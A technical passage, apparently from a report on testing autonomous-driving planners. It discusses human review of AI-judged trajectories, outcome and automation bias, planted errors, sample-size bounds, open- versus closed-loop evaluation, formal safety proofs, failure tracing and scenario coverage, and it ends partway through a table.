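Disagreements between reviewers are easier to interpret when reviewers judge each output separately. In *The Case for Negative Data* (2025), reviewers labelled each of ten possible actions in a scene as safe, unsafe or reasonable, so several actions could be acceptable at once.

Suppose ten people review a scenario in which a van blocks the lane on a street with a solid centre line, and six prefer passing while four prefer waiting. If all ten accept both plans when judging each plan separately, the split is a matter of taste and both plans belong in the accepted set. If the four reject passing because of the line, while the six think a blocked lane justifies crossing it, the rule is unclear and the developers have to settle it. If the four reject passing because they noticed an oncoming cyclist, the other six should review the scene again.

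Only the written reasons can distinguish the last two cases. Sun and colleagues found similar misunderstandings. Some annotators mistook a two-way road for a one-way road and saw no danger in a plan that drifted left. Helou and colleagues didn't collect reasons, but they recommend that future studies ask annotators to comment on each choice.

Reviewers can also disagree about the car's abilities rather than the road. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes two legal drives, one in which the car overtakes a slow vehicle and one in which it stays behind. A person who doubts that the car can return to its lane safely may prefer the drive in which it stays behind. The instructions should specify how accurately the car steers and brakes, so that reviewers don't each make their own assumption.

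A nearly unanimous vote can also reveal a faulty rule. Helou and colleagues compared the votes with a rulebook that experts had written without seeing them. Its rankings matched the crowd's on 78.9% of the pairs it could rank. In one pair, it ranked a drive that came much too close to a vehicle on the right above one that went slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators ranked them the other way, which suggests that a small violation of a high-ranking rule shouldn't outweigh a large violation of a lower one. In another pair, all 14 rejected a lane change that the car made only to keep the required distance from a pedestrian beside the road, so the required distance may have been too large.

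However, the annotators' votes shouldn't always overrule the experts. In the pair described above, most annotators chose hitting a vehicle over hitting a pedestrian, but two models trained on the votes ranked the two the other way around. The rulebook prevents that error because it ranks avoiding collisions with pedestrians above everything else.

### Keeping "undecided" as an answer

If reviewers can only accept or reject, they have to guess in hard cases, and the envelope will look more certain than it is. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) recommends in-between labels for finding these cases and handling them separately.

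Those cases must also stay in the statistics. In *DriveDNA* (2026), an auditor checked the labels on 240 driving clips and marked 212 as correct, 16 as wrong and 12 as unsure. The published agreement of 93.0% leaves out the unsure answers, but the auditor confirmed only 88.3% of all the labels. For "large headway", an unusually long gap to the car in front, counting the unsure answers lowers the figure from 84% to 70%. Removing hard cases from a test set raises scores in the same way. Song and colleagues discarded pairs they found too ambiguous, and Sun and colleagues removed more of them when they tested DriveJudge, so both judges probably look more reliable than they would in an envelope that keeps such pairs.

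Experienced reviewers may still disagree about borderline cases. In *Inconsistencies in rater-based assessments mainly affect borderline candidates*, examiners classified four students as pass, borderline or fail. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.07 overall and 0.09 among the experienced examiners, and they disagreed significantly more about the weaker students. Driving is a different task, but reviewers may also disagree about plans close to the limit of what is acceptable.

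### Hiding how the drive ended

A planner has to act before it knows what other road users will do. *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* argues that people evaluating a decision should consider only the information the decision-maker had or failed to obtain. In practice, people judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly, which psychologists call outcome bias.

*Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (Xiang, Zhang and Yan, 2025) studied this kind of judgement with more than 400 online participants, using videos of partly automated cars in incidents such as sudden braking and swerving. The average risk rating was 4.01 when the clip stopped before the incident and 4.61 when it included the incident. Some of that increase may be justified, because the rest of the clip gives more information about how dangerous the situation was.

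The wording of the question may also matter. In *Investigators are human too*, a study of patient-safety investigations, participants held staff more responsible when the outcome was worse, but didn't consider the incident more avoidable. A narrow question, such as whether the car could have stopped, may therefore be safer than asking who was at fault. But the avoidability ratings averaged about 4 out of 5 regardless of the outcome, and the study suggests hindsight may have raised all of them.

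Outcome bias can also make a reviewer too lenient. If a car passes the van 40 cm from its door and the door stays shut, the recording looks like a success. Xu and colleagues' raters could see the recorded future while scoring. Reviewers need to see that future to find collisions, but they should give a verdict before they do.

### Approving what the machine proposes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

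| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment doesn't show how they would have done without suggestions, and driving reviewers may behave differently. Still, the differences are large enough that it isn't safe to assume a human check will catch most of a tool's mistakes.

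*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested possible causes and remedies in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. Each participant checked ten supposedly AI-generated figures, some with errors planted by the researchers, against tables of greenhouse-gas emissions in company reports. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the definitions. Mistakes in an envelope are often of the last kind. A reviewer can easily notice an impossible speed, but needs to understand the system to see that a plausible requirement, such as property 2 of ACAS Xu, is wrong.

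Half of the participants had to supply the right number whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was no worse. This would still be a problem in an envelope, where a false acceptance is usually more dangerous than a false rejection. If rejecting a plan takes a written explanation and accepting it takes one click, reviewers have a reason to accept, so they should give a short reason for every verdict. Beck and colleagues also suggest having one group find the errors and another correct them.

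Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor showing three wrong suggestions at the start made a meaningful difference. Participants' attitude to AI mattered more. Sceptics missed fewer errors than people who liked AI, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Developers who believe in their own tool may therefore be the wrong people to check it, at least alone.

Explanations don't reliably help either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews medical studies in which an AI system's explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. Reviewers should therefore see DriveCritic's written reasoning only after they commit to a verdict. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) uses a milder safeguard. Reviewers see the AI judge's label but have to select their own from a list instead of approving it with one click, though the label can still influence them.

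Recording a verdict before and after the AI's suggestion makes that influence measurable. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this with pathologists who estimated percentages from tissue images. It counted a case of automation bias when the first estimate was on the right side of a threshold and both the AI's estimate and the final one were on the wrong side. It also measured how far people moved towards the suggestion:

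shift = |final − first| / ( |final − AI| + |final − first| )

If a reviewer first scores a plan 8 out of 10, sees an AI score of 4 and changes their own score to 5, the shift is 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75. A large shift isn't necessarily a mistake, since the AI may have been right, but only cases with known answers can show whether it was.

### Planting errors

Bad plans are rare among the outputs a good AI judge has accepted, and people are worse at finding things when those things are rarer. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a remedy with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among letters L. In the normal condition, students saw 250 images, 10% of which contained a T. The other condition added 50 images with feedback. For about half of the students, all 50 contained a T and were mixed randomly with the rest. For the others,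 half of the 50 contained a T, and all 50 appeared in one block.

The students then found significantly more of the real targets. The change accounted for about a quarter of the variation in detection not explained by other factors (partial eta squared = 0.25). False alarms stayed below 2.2%, and students took about 8% longer to decide that an image had no target. Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to the impression that targets are common. In earlier attempts, forcing people to wait before answering, or showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, had not removed the problem. Studies of adding a second person have produced conflicting results.

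Airports already use a similar method. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, gives screeners feedback and records their performance. In an envelope review, developers can insert plans that clip a parked van or run a red light, and pair some of them with a wrong AI verdict. They have to remove these entries after the review.

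The planted errors need to vary, because in a second experiment Becker and colleagues found that planted targets mostly helped people find targets of the same kind. If every planted plan hits a van, reviewers may get better at checking vans while still missing pedestrians. There also need to be enough planted errors to estimate the detection rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 27 of 30 has a measured detection rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%.

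### How many pairs to review

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly drawn situation-output pairs and find no wrong verdicts. By the earlier 3/n rule, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. More exactly, the bound is the error rate p at which (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of drawing n pairs with correct verdicts, equals 5%. If only 40 of the 300 pairs came from rare situations, the bound for those situations is about 7%.

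Both bounds assume that the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a fraction d, each bound has to be divided by d. Testers can estimate d by planting errors and measuring the fraction that the reviewers catch.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Bound after 300 clean pairs | Bound after 40 clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 14% |
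| 20% | 5.0% | 36% |

The last row corresponds roughly to the inexperienced radiologists who were given wrong suggestions. At that level, reviewing 300 pairs gives about the same bound as reviewing 60 pairs would with perfect reviewers.

The pairs also have to be independent. Three hundred moments from ten drives may contain the same mistake many times or not at all, so each pair should ideally come from a different drive. One error among the 300 pairs raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%, even if the reviewers correct it, because the sample represents the pairs that nobody checked. The developers need a new sample to claim a lower rate after changing the envelope.

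### Where to spend the hours

Review time depends on how much a reviewer has to do for each pair. Sun and colleagues' annotators took about 5 to 7 seconds to decide whether a plan added a threat, so one person could label 300 pairs in about half an hour. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a study of AI-generated video advertisements, reviewers who answered several questions without seeing the AI judges' findings took a median of 2.9 minutes per video. An envelope review with written reasons probably takes closer to three minutes per pair, or 15 hours for 300 pairs. At that rate, reviewing 300 pairs for each of Waymo's eleven scenario types would take 165 hours of reviewer time, or 330 if two people review each pair.

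It makes sense to spend more of the review time where errors are likely or dangerous. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, a 90% accurate judge accepted 7,776, including 153 bad ones. Suppose a second judge rejects 776 of the accepted pairs, including 100 of the bad ones. Reviewing the 776 rejected pairs takes 39 hours and could uncover all 100. A random sample of 776 accepted pairs would include only about 15 bad ones.

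There is some evidence that AI judges do worst where people disagree. When Sun and colleagues removed scenes that their three researchers had labeled differently, a small trained judge's accuracy rose from 72% to 93%. The published rates suggest that only about 14 scenes remained in that test, so this is a weak result.

Because both judges can make the same mistake, reviewers have to spend some of their time checking pairs that both judges accepted. The following plan assumes that 1,000 of those 7,000 pairs come from rare situations.

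| Group | Pairs | Pairs to review | Hours at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge rejects | 2,224 | 2,224 | 111 |
| Only the second judge rejects | 776 | 776 | 39 |
| Both accept, rare situation | 1,000 | 300 | 15 |
| Both accept, common situation | 6,000 | 300 | 15 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,600 | 180 |

Reviewing everything once would take 500 hours. If the remaining 53 bad pairs are all in rare situations, the 300 rare pairs in this plan would include about 16 of them, while a random sample of 600 from all 7,000 would include fewer than five. For situations where a mistake could kill someone, even a 1% bound may be too high. A bound of 0.1% would require about 3,000 clean pairs, but the group contains only 1,000, so the developers would do better to review them all, which would take 50 hours.

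If reviewers sample rare situations more heavily than common ones, the developers have to weight each group's error rate by its share of all the pairs. Suppose reviewers find six errors among the 300 rare pairs they check and none among the 300 common ones. The simple average is 1%, but rare pairs make up only a seventh of the 7,000, so the correct estimate for the full set is about 0.3%. The developers should report the 2% error rate for rare situations separately, because it can't be seen in the overall figure.

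## Running the model against the envelope and tracing failures

After the review, testers run the planner and check its outputs against the envelope. In an open-loop run they can judge each output independently, but in a closed-loop run a small error in one decision changes the situation for the next one.

Suppose a planner makes ten decisions a second and each has a 0.999 probability of passing. An open-loop test would show a pass rate of 99.9%. If the decisions are independent, the planner passes all 600 decisions in a minute with probability 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%. To get through 99% of minutes without a failed decision, it would need a pass probability of about 0.99998 per decision.

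Real decisions aren't independent, which can make the result better or worse. Failures tend to come in bursts, since a planner that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. If the failed decisions came in bursts of ten, about 94% of minutes would have no failures. But a planner that brakes too late ends up closer to the car in front, which makes the next decision harder. Decisions that are each accepted can also add up to a failure. A car that drifts 1 cm further left with every decision is a metre out of place after ten seconds.

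As a closed-loop run proceeds, the camera images may show the road from a position that appears nowhere in the logs, and the envelope has no rated trajectories for that position. Testers can still apply the rules throughout the run and send reviewers any moments the rules leave undecided.

### How well open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving

Closed-loop runs need a simulator and far more computing, so developers would like to predict their results from open-loop scores. The distance between a plan and the recorded drive is a poor predictor. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven planners in CARLA, in traffic that reacts to the tested car. The rank correlation between distance error and driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that planners with smaller errors always scored higher. With only seven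 planners, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

Scores that check a plan for collisions and progress predict closed-loop results better. In *NAVSIM* (2024), the benchmark's score tracked those results more closely than an older open-loop score did. The match was closer when the closed-loop run lasted 4 seconds, about as long as the plan, than when it lasted 15 seconds.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, found a way to include some of the feedback without a full simulation:

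1. The planner receives real camera images and plans the next 4 seconds. A simple simulation carries out the plan and scores it.
2. Before the test, software renders images from other places the car might have reached by then. They lie around the human driver's position, 0.5 m apart sideways and 5 m apart along the road.
3. The planner makes a new plan from each of these places, and each plan gets a score.
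4. The software averages these scores, giving the most weight to places near the end of the first plan, and multiplies the average by the first score.

The method gives higher scores to planners that can recover from their own errors. Cao and colleagues compared it with 8-second closed-loop runs for 83 planners in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic. The method's scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in the closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best open-loop score. The method needed an average of 13 planner runs per scenario instead of 80, but each scene first took one to two hours to render.

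These figures probably overstate how well the score would tell good planners apart. The 83 include ten that follow a fixed motion regardless of traffic, whose poor results are easy to predict. All 83 also received true object positions, so the comparison doesn't cover perception errors. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the score predicts driving on real roads.

Wang and colleagues also compared NAVSIM's original score with results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. They had both scores for eight planners, and the table lists the five with the highest NAVSIM scores.

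| Planner | NAVSIM score | No-collision part | Progress part | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |

Across the eight planners, the rank correlation was 0.90, but with so few, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. The no-collision score alone had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress. All eight planners had no-collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5, so that score hardly distinguishes them. An envelope may have the same problem once most planners pass nearly every entry.

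SafeDrive had the best no-collision score but drove worse in closed loop than two planners with lower NAVSIM scores. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which Bench2Drive penalises. Their data make that explanation doubtful, because VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM and still did better in closed loop. The version of the driving score used in this comparison also counts slow driving separately. Finding the cause would require examining SafeDrive's failed drives.

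Wang and colleagues also suggest that small errors compound, though they haven't tested this explanation. A planner that is slightly slow for four seconds loses about 2% of its progress score, but on a longer drive it may miss a green light and run out of time. A clearer weakness of NAVSIM's first version is that other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. A planner can therefore cut in sharply and still pass the test, even if a real driver behind it would have had to brake.

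Bench2Drive's traffic does react, but its images are computer graphics. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a newer simulator, AlpaSim, that runs closed-loop tests with realistically rendered camera images.

### When passing every step makes the whole drive safe

For some controllers, engineers can write the accepted sets so that a controller that never leaves them never crashes. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), do this in three steps:

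1. Engineers describe the physics and a range of allowed actions in differential dynamic logic, a language for proofs about computer-controlled machines. They prove that any controller that keeps to the allowed actions is safe for an unlimited time.
2. Software turns the proof into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, which specifies the allowed actions in each state.
3. A solver searches for an input at which the network breaks the condition. If there is none, the network inherits the safety proof.

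One of their examples is a cruise controller that approaches a car driving at constant speed. In a simplified version, suppose the closing speed is 10 m/s and the controller can brake at 5 m/s². Braking at once would use 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m of the gap, so the gap must never fall below 10 m at this closing speed. If the controller acts every half second, holding speed shortens the gap by 5 m before it can act again. With a gap of 16 m, the accepted set includes holding speed, because 11 m would remain. With a gap of 14 m, only 9 m would remain, so the accepted set excludes holding speed and the car has to brake.

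Every accepted action therefore leaves enough room to brake at the next step. The proof covers every state the car can reach through accepted actions, so the engineer doesn't have to multiply 600 probabilities.

Teuber and colleagues tested networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They assumed the other aircraft was flying level and left out "clear of conflict" advisories. Each previous advisory has a separate network, and they analysed eight of these networks. Two were safe, and the other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, the network told the pilot to climb and then reversed the advice, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

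In another experiment, they trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but the solver found it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because certain unlikely gusts would make it fail. Ordinary test runs had not revealed this.

The guarantee depends on the physics in the model. In the cruise-control example, it fails if the car in front brakes or if the tested car's brakes are weaker than assumed. The network must also receive the true gap. If the sensors can overstate the gap by 2 m, a reading of 16 m could mean 14 m, and holding speed is no longer acceptable. The controller could assume the worst case consistent with the reading, as Miao and colleagues' car did, but it would need a reliable limit on the perception error.

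Network size is the other obstacle. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs, far fewer than a camera-based planner has. The method is therefore more promising for a small controller that receives an object list than for a planner that works directly from images.

### Tracing a failed test

A failed test doesn't always mean that the planner drove badly. The simulator may have misbehaved, the verdict may have been wrong, or the situation may have been hopeless. Testers can separate these causes as follows:

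1. Repeat the run with the same software, settings and random numbers, to confirm that the failure recurs.
2. Check the images, the physics and the behaviour of the other road users for simulator errors.
3. Work out if any safe action was available, both at the moment of failure and a few seconds earlier.
4. Have a reviewer who hasn't seen the verdict judge the output again.
5. If the planner was at fault, repeat the run with true object positions. If it now passes, the cause probably lies in the perception model.

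Cao and colleagues checked their rendered images with LTF, a camera-based planner trained only on real ones.

| Images | Accuracy of LTF's map of its surroundings | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered, same positions | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered, displaced positions | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Rendering alone lowered LTF's planning score by only 1.3 points, while the displaced positions lowered it by another 16.8. Cao and colleagues conclude that the planner performs poorly in unfamiliar positions. That is probably right, but some of the displaced positions are also inherently harder. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that receives true object positions, dropped from 98.8 to 90.6 on staying within the drivable area. Rendering did make LTF's map considerably less accurate, so a failed perception test in this simulator might well be caused by the simulator.

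Many simulated crashes are the fault of other vehicles. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, collected counts from earlier studies:

| How the studies made the scenarios | Crashes | Not the tested car's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts, other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 25 (24%) |

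Crashes that other vehicles cause aren't all unavoidable, because a careful driver can often avoid a crash that somebody else is about to cause.

Li and colleagues work out when a car joining a main road has a safe option. It can wait if it has room to stop before the merge point. It can go if it reaches that point before the next car on the main road and can then stop behind any vehicle ahead. Suppose the car is 15 m from the merge point at 10 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 10 m to stop, so it can wait. If it goes, it reaches the merge point after 1.3 seconds at 12.6 m/s. For that to be safe, a car approaching at 20 m/s has to be at least 26.5 m from the merge point, and a stationary vehicle ahead has to be at least 16 m past it.

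If the test begins 8 m from the merge point, the car can no longer stop in time. It can still merge if the approaching car is at least 15 m away. If the approaching car is 12 m away, no planner with these limits can pass the test.

Such calculations are harder in heavy traffic. In *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, Enişer (2025) looks for outcomes that are undesirable but avoidable. He counts a failure as a bug if the best possible planner would have failed less often from the same starting point. That planner is usually impossible to compute, so he compares a situation with an easier version of it, such as the same road with fewer obstacles. If the planner being tested passes the harder version but fails the easier one, the failure was avoidable, because the driving that worked in the harder version would also have worked in the easier one.

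Enişer tried this on three simulated games, including one about highway driving, and found thousands of avoidable failures in well-trained models. The method is inconclusive when the planner fails both versions. It also requires that the easier version really is easier. For example, removing a slow car from a simulated street may let the car behind it speed up, which could make the scenario harder.

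Passes need checking too. Li and colleagues describe a merge in which both cars travel at the same speed and collide only if their distances from the merge point differ by 10 m or less. If one starts 20 m further from that point than the other, the tested car passes even if it ignores the other car. Testers can find such scenarios by running a dummy planner that only holds its speed. If the dummy passes a scenario, another planner's pass there is little evidence of how it deals with traffic.

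Testers should also group failures by cause before counting them. DoppelTest, another scenario generator, produced 52 crashes in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct. The other 48 repeated them with changes to objects that did not affect the tested car.

### When repeated runs disagree

Simulators and planners often use random numbers, so the same scenario can end differently each time. Wang and colleagues estimate that a planner's CARLA driving score varies by about 5 points between runs with different random seeds, the starting values for generating random numbers. Published scores usually come from a single run, so SparseDriveV2's 6-point lead over DriveSuprim may be partly due to chance.

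A single passing run is weak evidence. A planner that crashes in 10% of runs passes a single run 90% of the time, and testers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. They should record how many runs failed rather than rerun a failed test until it passes. Keeping the random seed fixed helps them find the cause of a failure, and varying it lets them measure how often the failure happens.

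Chance also affects comparisons between situations. One of Enişer's tests runs a model ten times in an original situation and ten times in an easier one, and requires at least as many successes in the easier one. If the runs are independent, a model that succeeds 80% of the time in both situations fails this test by chance about 39% of the time. Enişer uses the same ten seeds for both situations, which should reduce these chance failures, but a tester would still want more than ten runs before reporting a bug.

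Li and colleagues argue that coverage means little if testers can't reproduce a planner's behaviour. Nobody can test every situation, so testers assume that a pass in one situation implies a pass in related ones. Li and colleagues checked two such assumptions on eight driving systems, four with separate modules and four end-to-end AI models.

One assumption is that a system which passes a hard case also passes easier ones. Five of the eight systems violated this assumption, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases in the affected scenario types. By Enişer's argument, those failures were avoidable. For example, a system called LMDrive merged successfully ahead of a car 35 m away, but waited when a second car, which should have made no difference, was following 10 m behind the first.

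The other assumption is that a system that passes a test from one starting point also passes from every later point on its path. Li and colleagues call this determinacy. Restarting the system partway through a manoeuvre should lead to the same result, even if the system had more than one possible response at the start. None of the eight systems was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking. CARLA's autopilot crossed a junction safely from 5 m/s. When the researchers restarted it from a point on that drive, with the other car where it had been at that moment, it accelerated less and crashed.

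Apollo's braking shows a similar effect. It needed 26 m more to stop when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to 27.5 m/s from 30 m/s. The difference may come from a delay in braking rather than a fault in planning. The car that started at 30 m/s is already braking as it passes 27.5 m/s, while the car that starts at 27.5 m/s has yet to begin. A delay of 0.95 seconds would account for the whole difference. Li and colleagues describe the car's state by its position and speed, which leaves out how hard it is braking and anything the software has stored in memory.

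Their conclusion is too strong for tests on randomly drawn scenarios. If 300 such scenarios all pass, the 1% bound on the failure rate still holds, because it doesn't assume that one pass implies another. But they are right that testers can't treat a situation as covered just because the planner passed through it during a longer drive. An envelope entry for a closed-loop test should therefore record the car's acceleration and the planner's stored memory as well as the positions and speeds. If testers can't restore that memory, they can start the run several seconds earlier and let the planner rebuild it.

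## Measuring coverage of rare situations

The tests a planner passes are evidence only about the situations that the test runs reached. Some gaps are easy to find because the developers listed a situation, such as overtaking a cyclist in the rain, but nobody tested it. Testers can count these gaps, but they can only estimate how often a car will meet a situation that nobody thought to list.

### Combinations of conditions

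Suppose the developers describe the ODD with ten parameters, such as weather, light, road type and traffic density, and give each one five values. That makes 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At two minutes per run, one computer would need 37 years to simulate them all.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of test runs by covering every small combination of parameter values, usually every pair. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each of these has 25 pairs of values, for a total of 1,125. A single run sets all ten parameters, so it covers 45 of them.

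| What the tests have to cover | Combinations | Covered by one run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Every pair of values | 1,125 | 45 | more than 25 |
| Every triple of values | 15,000 | 120 | more than 125 |
| Every full combination | 9,765,625 | 1 | 9,765,625 |

A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of parameter values of the chosen size. According to Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so an eleventh parameter requires few extra tests.

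Testing every pair of conditions can still miss a fault that occurs only when three are combined. Suppose a planner overlooks pedestrians only at night, on a wet road, with oncoming headlights in view. Any two of these conditions occur together in some run, but all three may never occur together. Forty runs can include at most 40 of the 125 possible combinations of those three parameters.

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) cites earlier research in which software failures typically involved one or two parameters, and generally fewer than six. That is a good reason to test pairs of parameters in conventional software. A learned model may depend on larger combinations because, as Lanus and Freeman point out, engineers generally don't need AI when a single feature predicts the answer.

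Lanus and Freeman measure coverage as the share of possible combinations of values that a dataset includes. Their example dataset consists of an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl, and records whether each has hair, whether it bears live young, and whether it lives in the ocean or the woods. It includes 10 of the 12 possible pairs of values, so its coverage is 83%. One missing pair is hair without live birth, which is very rare in nature, although the platypus has it. The other is living in the ocean without bearing live young, which is true of thousands of fish species. Both gaps lower coverage equally, so developers who calculate coverage for driving should also record how common and how dangerous each missing combination is.

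Coverage also depends on choosing parameters that affect the model. Lanus and Freeman describe an experiment on satellite images of aircraft, in which researchers left one combination of conditions out of the training data, retrained the model and measured the effect. Image resolution, landscape and time of day affected both false alarms and missed aircraft. The season affected only missed aircraft, and the camera angle affected neither. Testers who included the camera angle in a coverage score would therefore run unnecessary tests, and they would miss a gap if they left out the time of day.

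Developers can also use this measure to check for problems before they move a model to a new area. A model trained on aircraft images from Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, but a model trained in the north did just as well in the south. The northern images also covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern images did of the northern pairs. This is only one comparison, but a developer could make a similar one with little effort before sending a car to another city.

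Numerical parameters cause a further problem because developers have to divide them into ranges, and a run at 31 km/h then counts as covering the range from 30 to 50 km/h as fully as a run at 49 km/h. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore requires tests at both ends of each range, as well as combinations of two or three parameters. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a method that samples values within each range, often at their real-world frequencies, then groups similar samples and tests the centre of each group. This requires fewer runs, but each centre is an average, so the method can miss the extreme values at which rare failures are most likely.

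*WM-Cov* (2026) combines the coverage of single values and of pairs into one score:

coverage = α × (weighted average for single values) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

With α = 0.5, a test set that covers every individual value but only 40% of pairs scores 70%, the same as one that covers 80% of individual values and 60% of pairs. The two sets need different additions, so developers should report coverage of individual values and pairs separately. *WM-Cov* also counts types of failure toward coverage. If its list of failure types has no entry for "no failure", a perfect planner could never reach full coverage. Even with that entry, a better planner would tend to score lower.

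There is no agreed score at which testing is complete. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in industry, includes only one study on the completeness of end-to-end driving tests.

### Coverage of traffic scenes

Parameters such as weather and light don't describe what other road users do. To measure coverage of that behaviour, developers can list types of interaction and count how often each occurs in their logs. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) reports that a person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label one short scene. At that rate, labelling the paper's 90,000 scenes would take at least 15,000 hours.

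Yildiz and colleagues replaced most of that work with two models. The scenes came from the self-driving company Nuro, and the list of 68 types of conflict came from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers. Examples include a near rear-end collision and a vehicle turning across another's path. They proceeded in four steps:

1. A mostly automatic tool designed by experts labelled 10,000 scenes.
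2. Yildiz and colleagues used 8,000 of these to train Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 12 billion parameters, to answer yes or no for each type of conflict from a few frames.
3. Gemma labelled the other 80,000 scenes.
4. SCOUT, a much smaller network, learned to reproduce Gemma's labels from values that the car's perception software had already computed.

They then tested both models on the 2,000 scenes left over from the second step. The F1 score in the table, which is 1 for a perfect labeller, combines the share of the model's detections that are correct with the share of actual conflicts that it detects.

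| Labeller | F1 score | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.84 | 69.4 s |
| SCOUT | 0.80 | 7.3 s |
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 0.58 | 2.4 s |

SCOUT is nearly as accurate as Gemma and takes about a tenth of the time. But the scores are averages over four broad groups of conflicts, so they don't measure how well either model labels a rare type. A conflict that occurs in one scene in a thousand would appear in about two of the 2,000 test scenes, too few to measure accuracy on that type. The reference labels also came mostly from software, although they are called human labels in the results.

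Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Gemma's labels matched the reference exactly in 76.2% of scenes, while 84.5% of individual labels matched. With 68 labels per scene, Gemma would have had to get an average of about 44 wrong in each scene that contained a mistake. The 84.5% may exclude conflicts that both sets of labels mark as absent. Yildiz and colleagues also report that 45 of the 68 types are more unbalanced than 70/30. The other 23 must then each occur in at least 30% of scenes, so an average ten-second scene would contain at least about seven conflicts. The reference tool may therefore have reported too many conflicts.

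False alarms are a serious problem for rare types because they hide gaps in coverage. Suppose the logs contain no wrong-way drivers, but the labeller mistakenly reports one in 0.1% of scenes. Among 90,000 scenes it would report 90 wrong-way drivers, and the developers would think they had plenty of examples. People can catch these errors by checking every scene with a rare label, which would take 15 to 23 hours for those 90. Missed conflicts are harder to find, because SCOUT relies on perception software and may miss the same things that software misses.

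*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) describes each moment of traffic as a graph. Each road user is a node, and the links show who is leading, following, driving alongside or coming towards whom. The software leaves out redundant links, such as one between the first and third cars in a queue. Mühlenstädt and Bause wrote 18 patterns by hand, each with two to five road users. They searched for these patterns in 17,000 recorded scenes from Argoverse 2, a collection from six American cities, and in 2,050 scenes of largely random traffic simulated in CARLA.

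| Pattern | Share of recorded scenes | Share of simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle following another, away from others | 31.8% | 42.3% |
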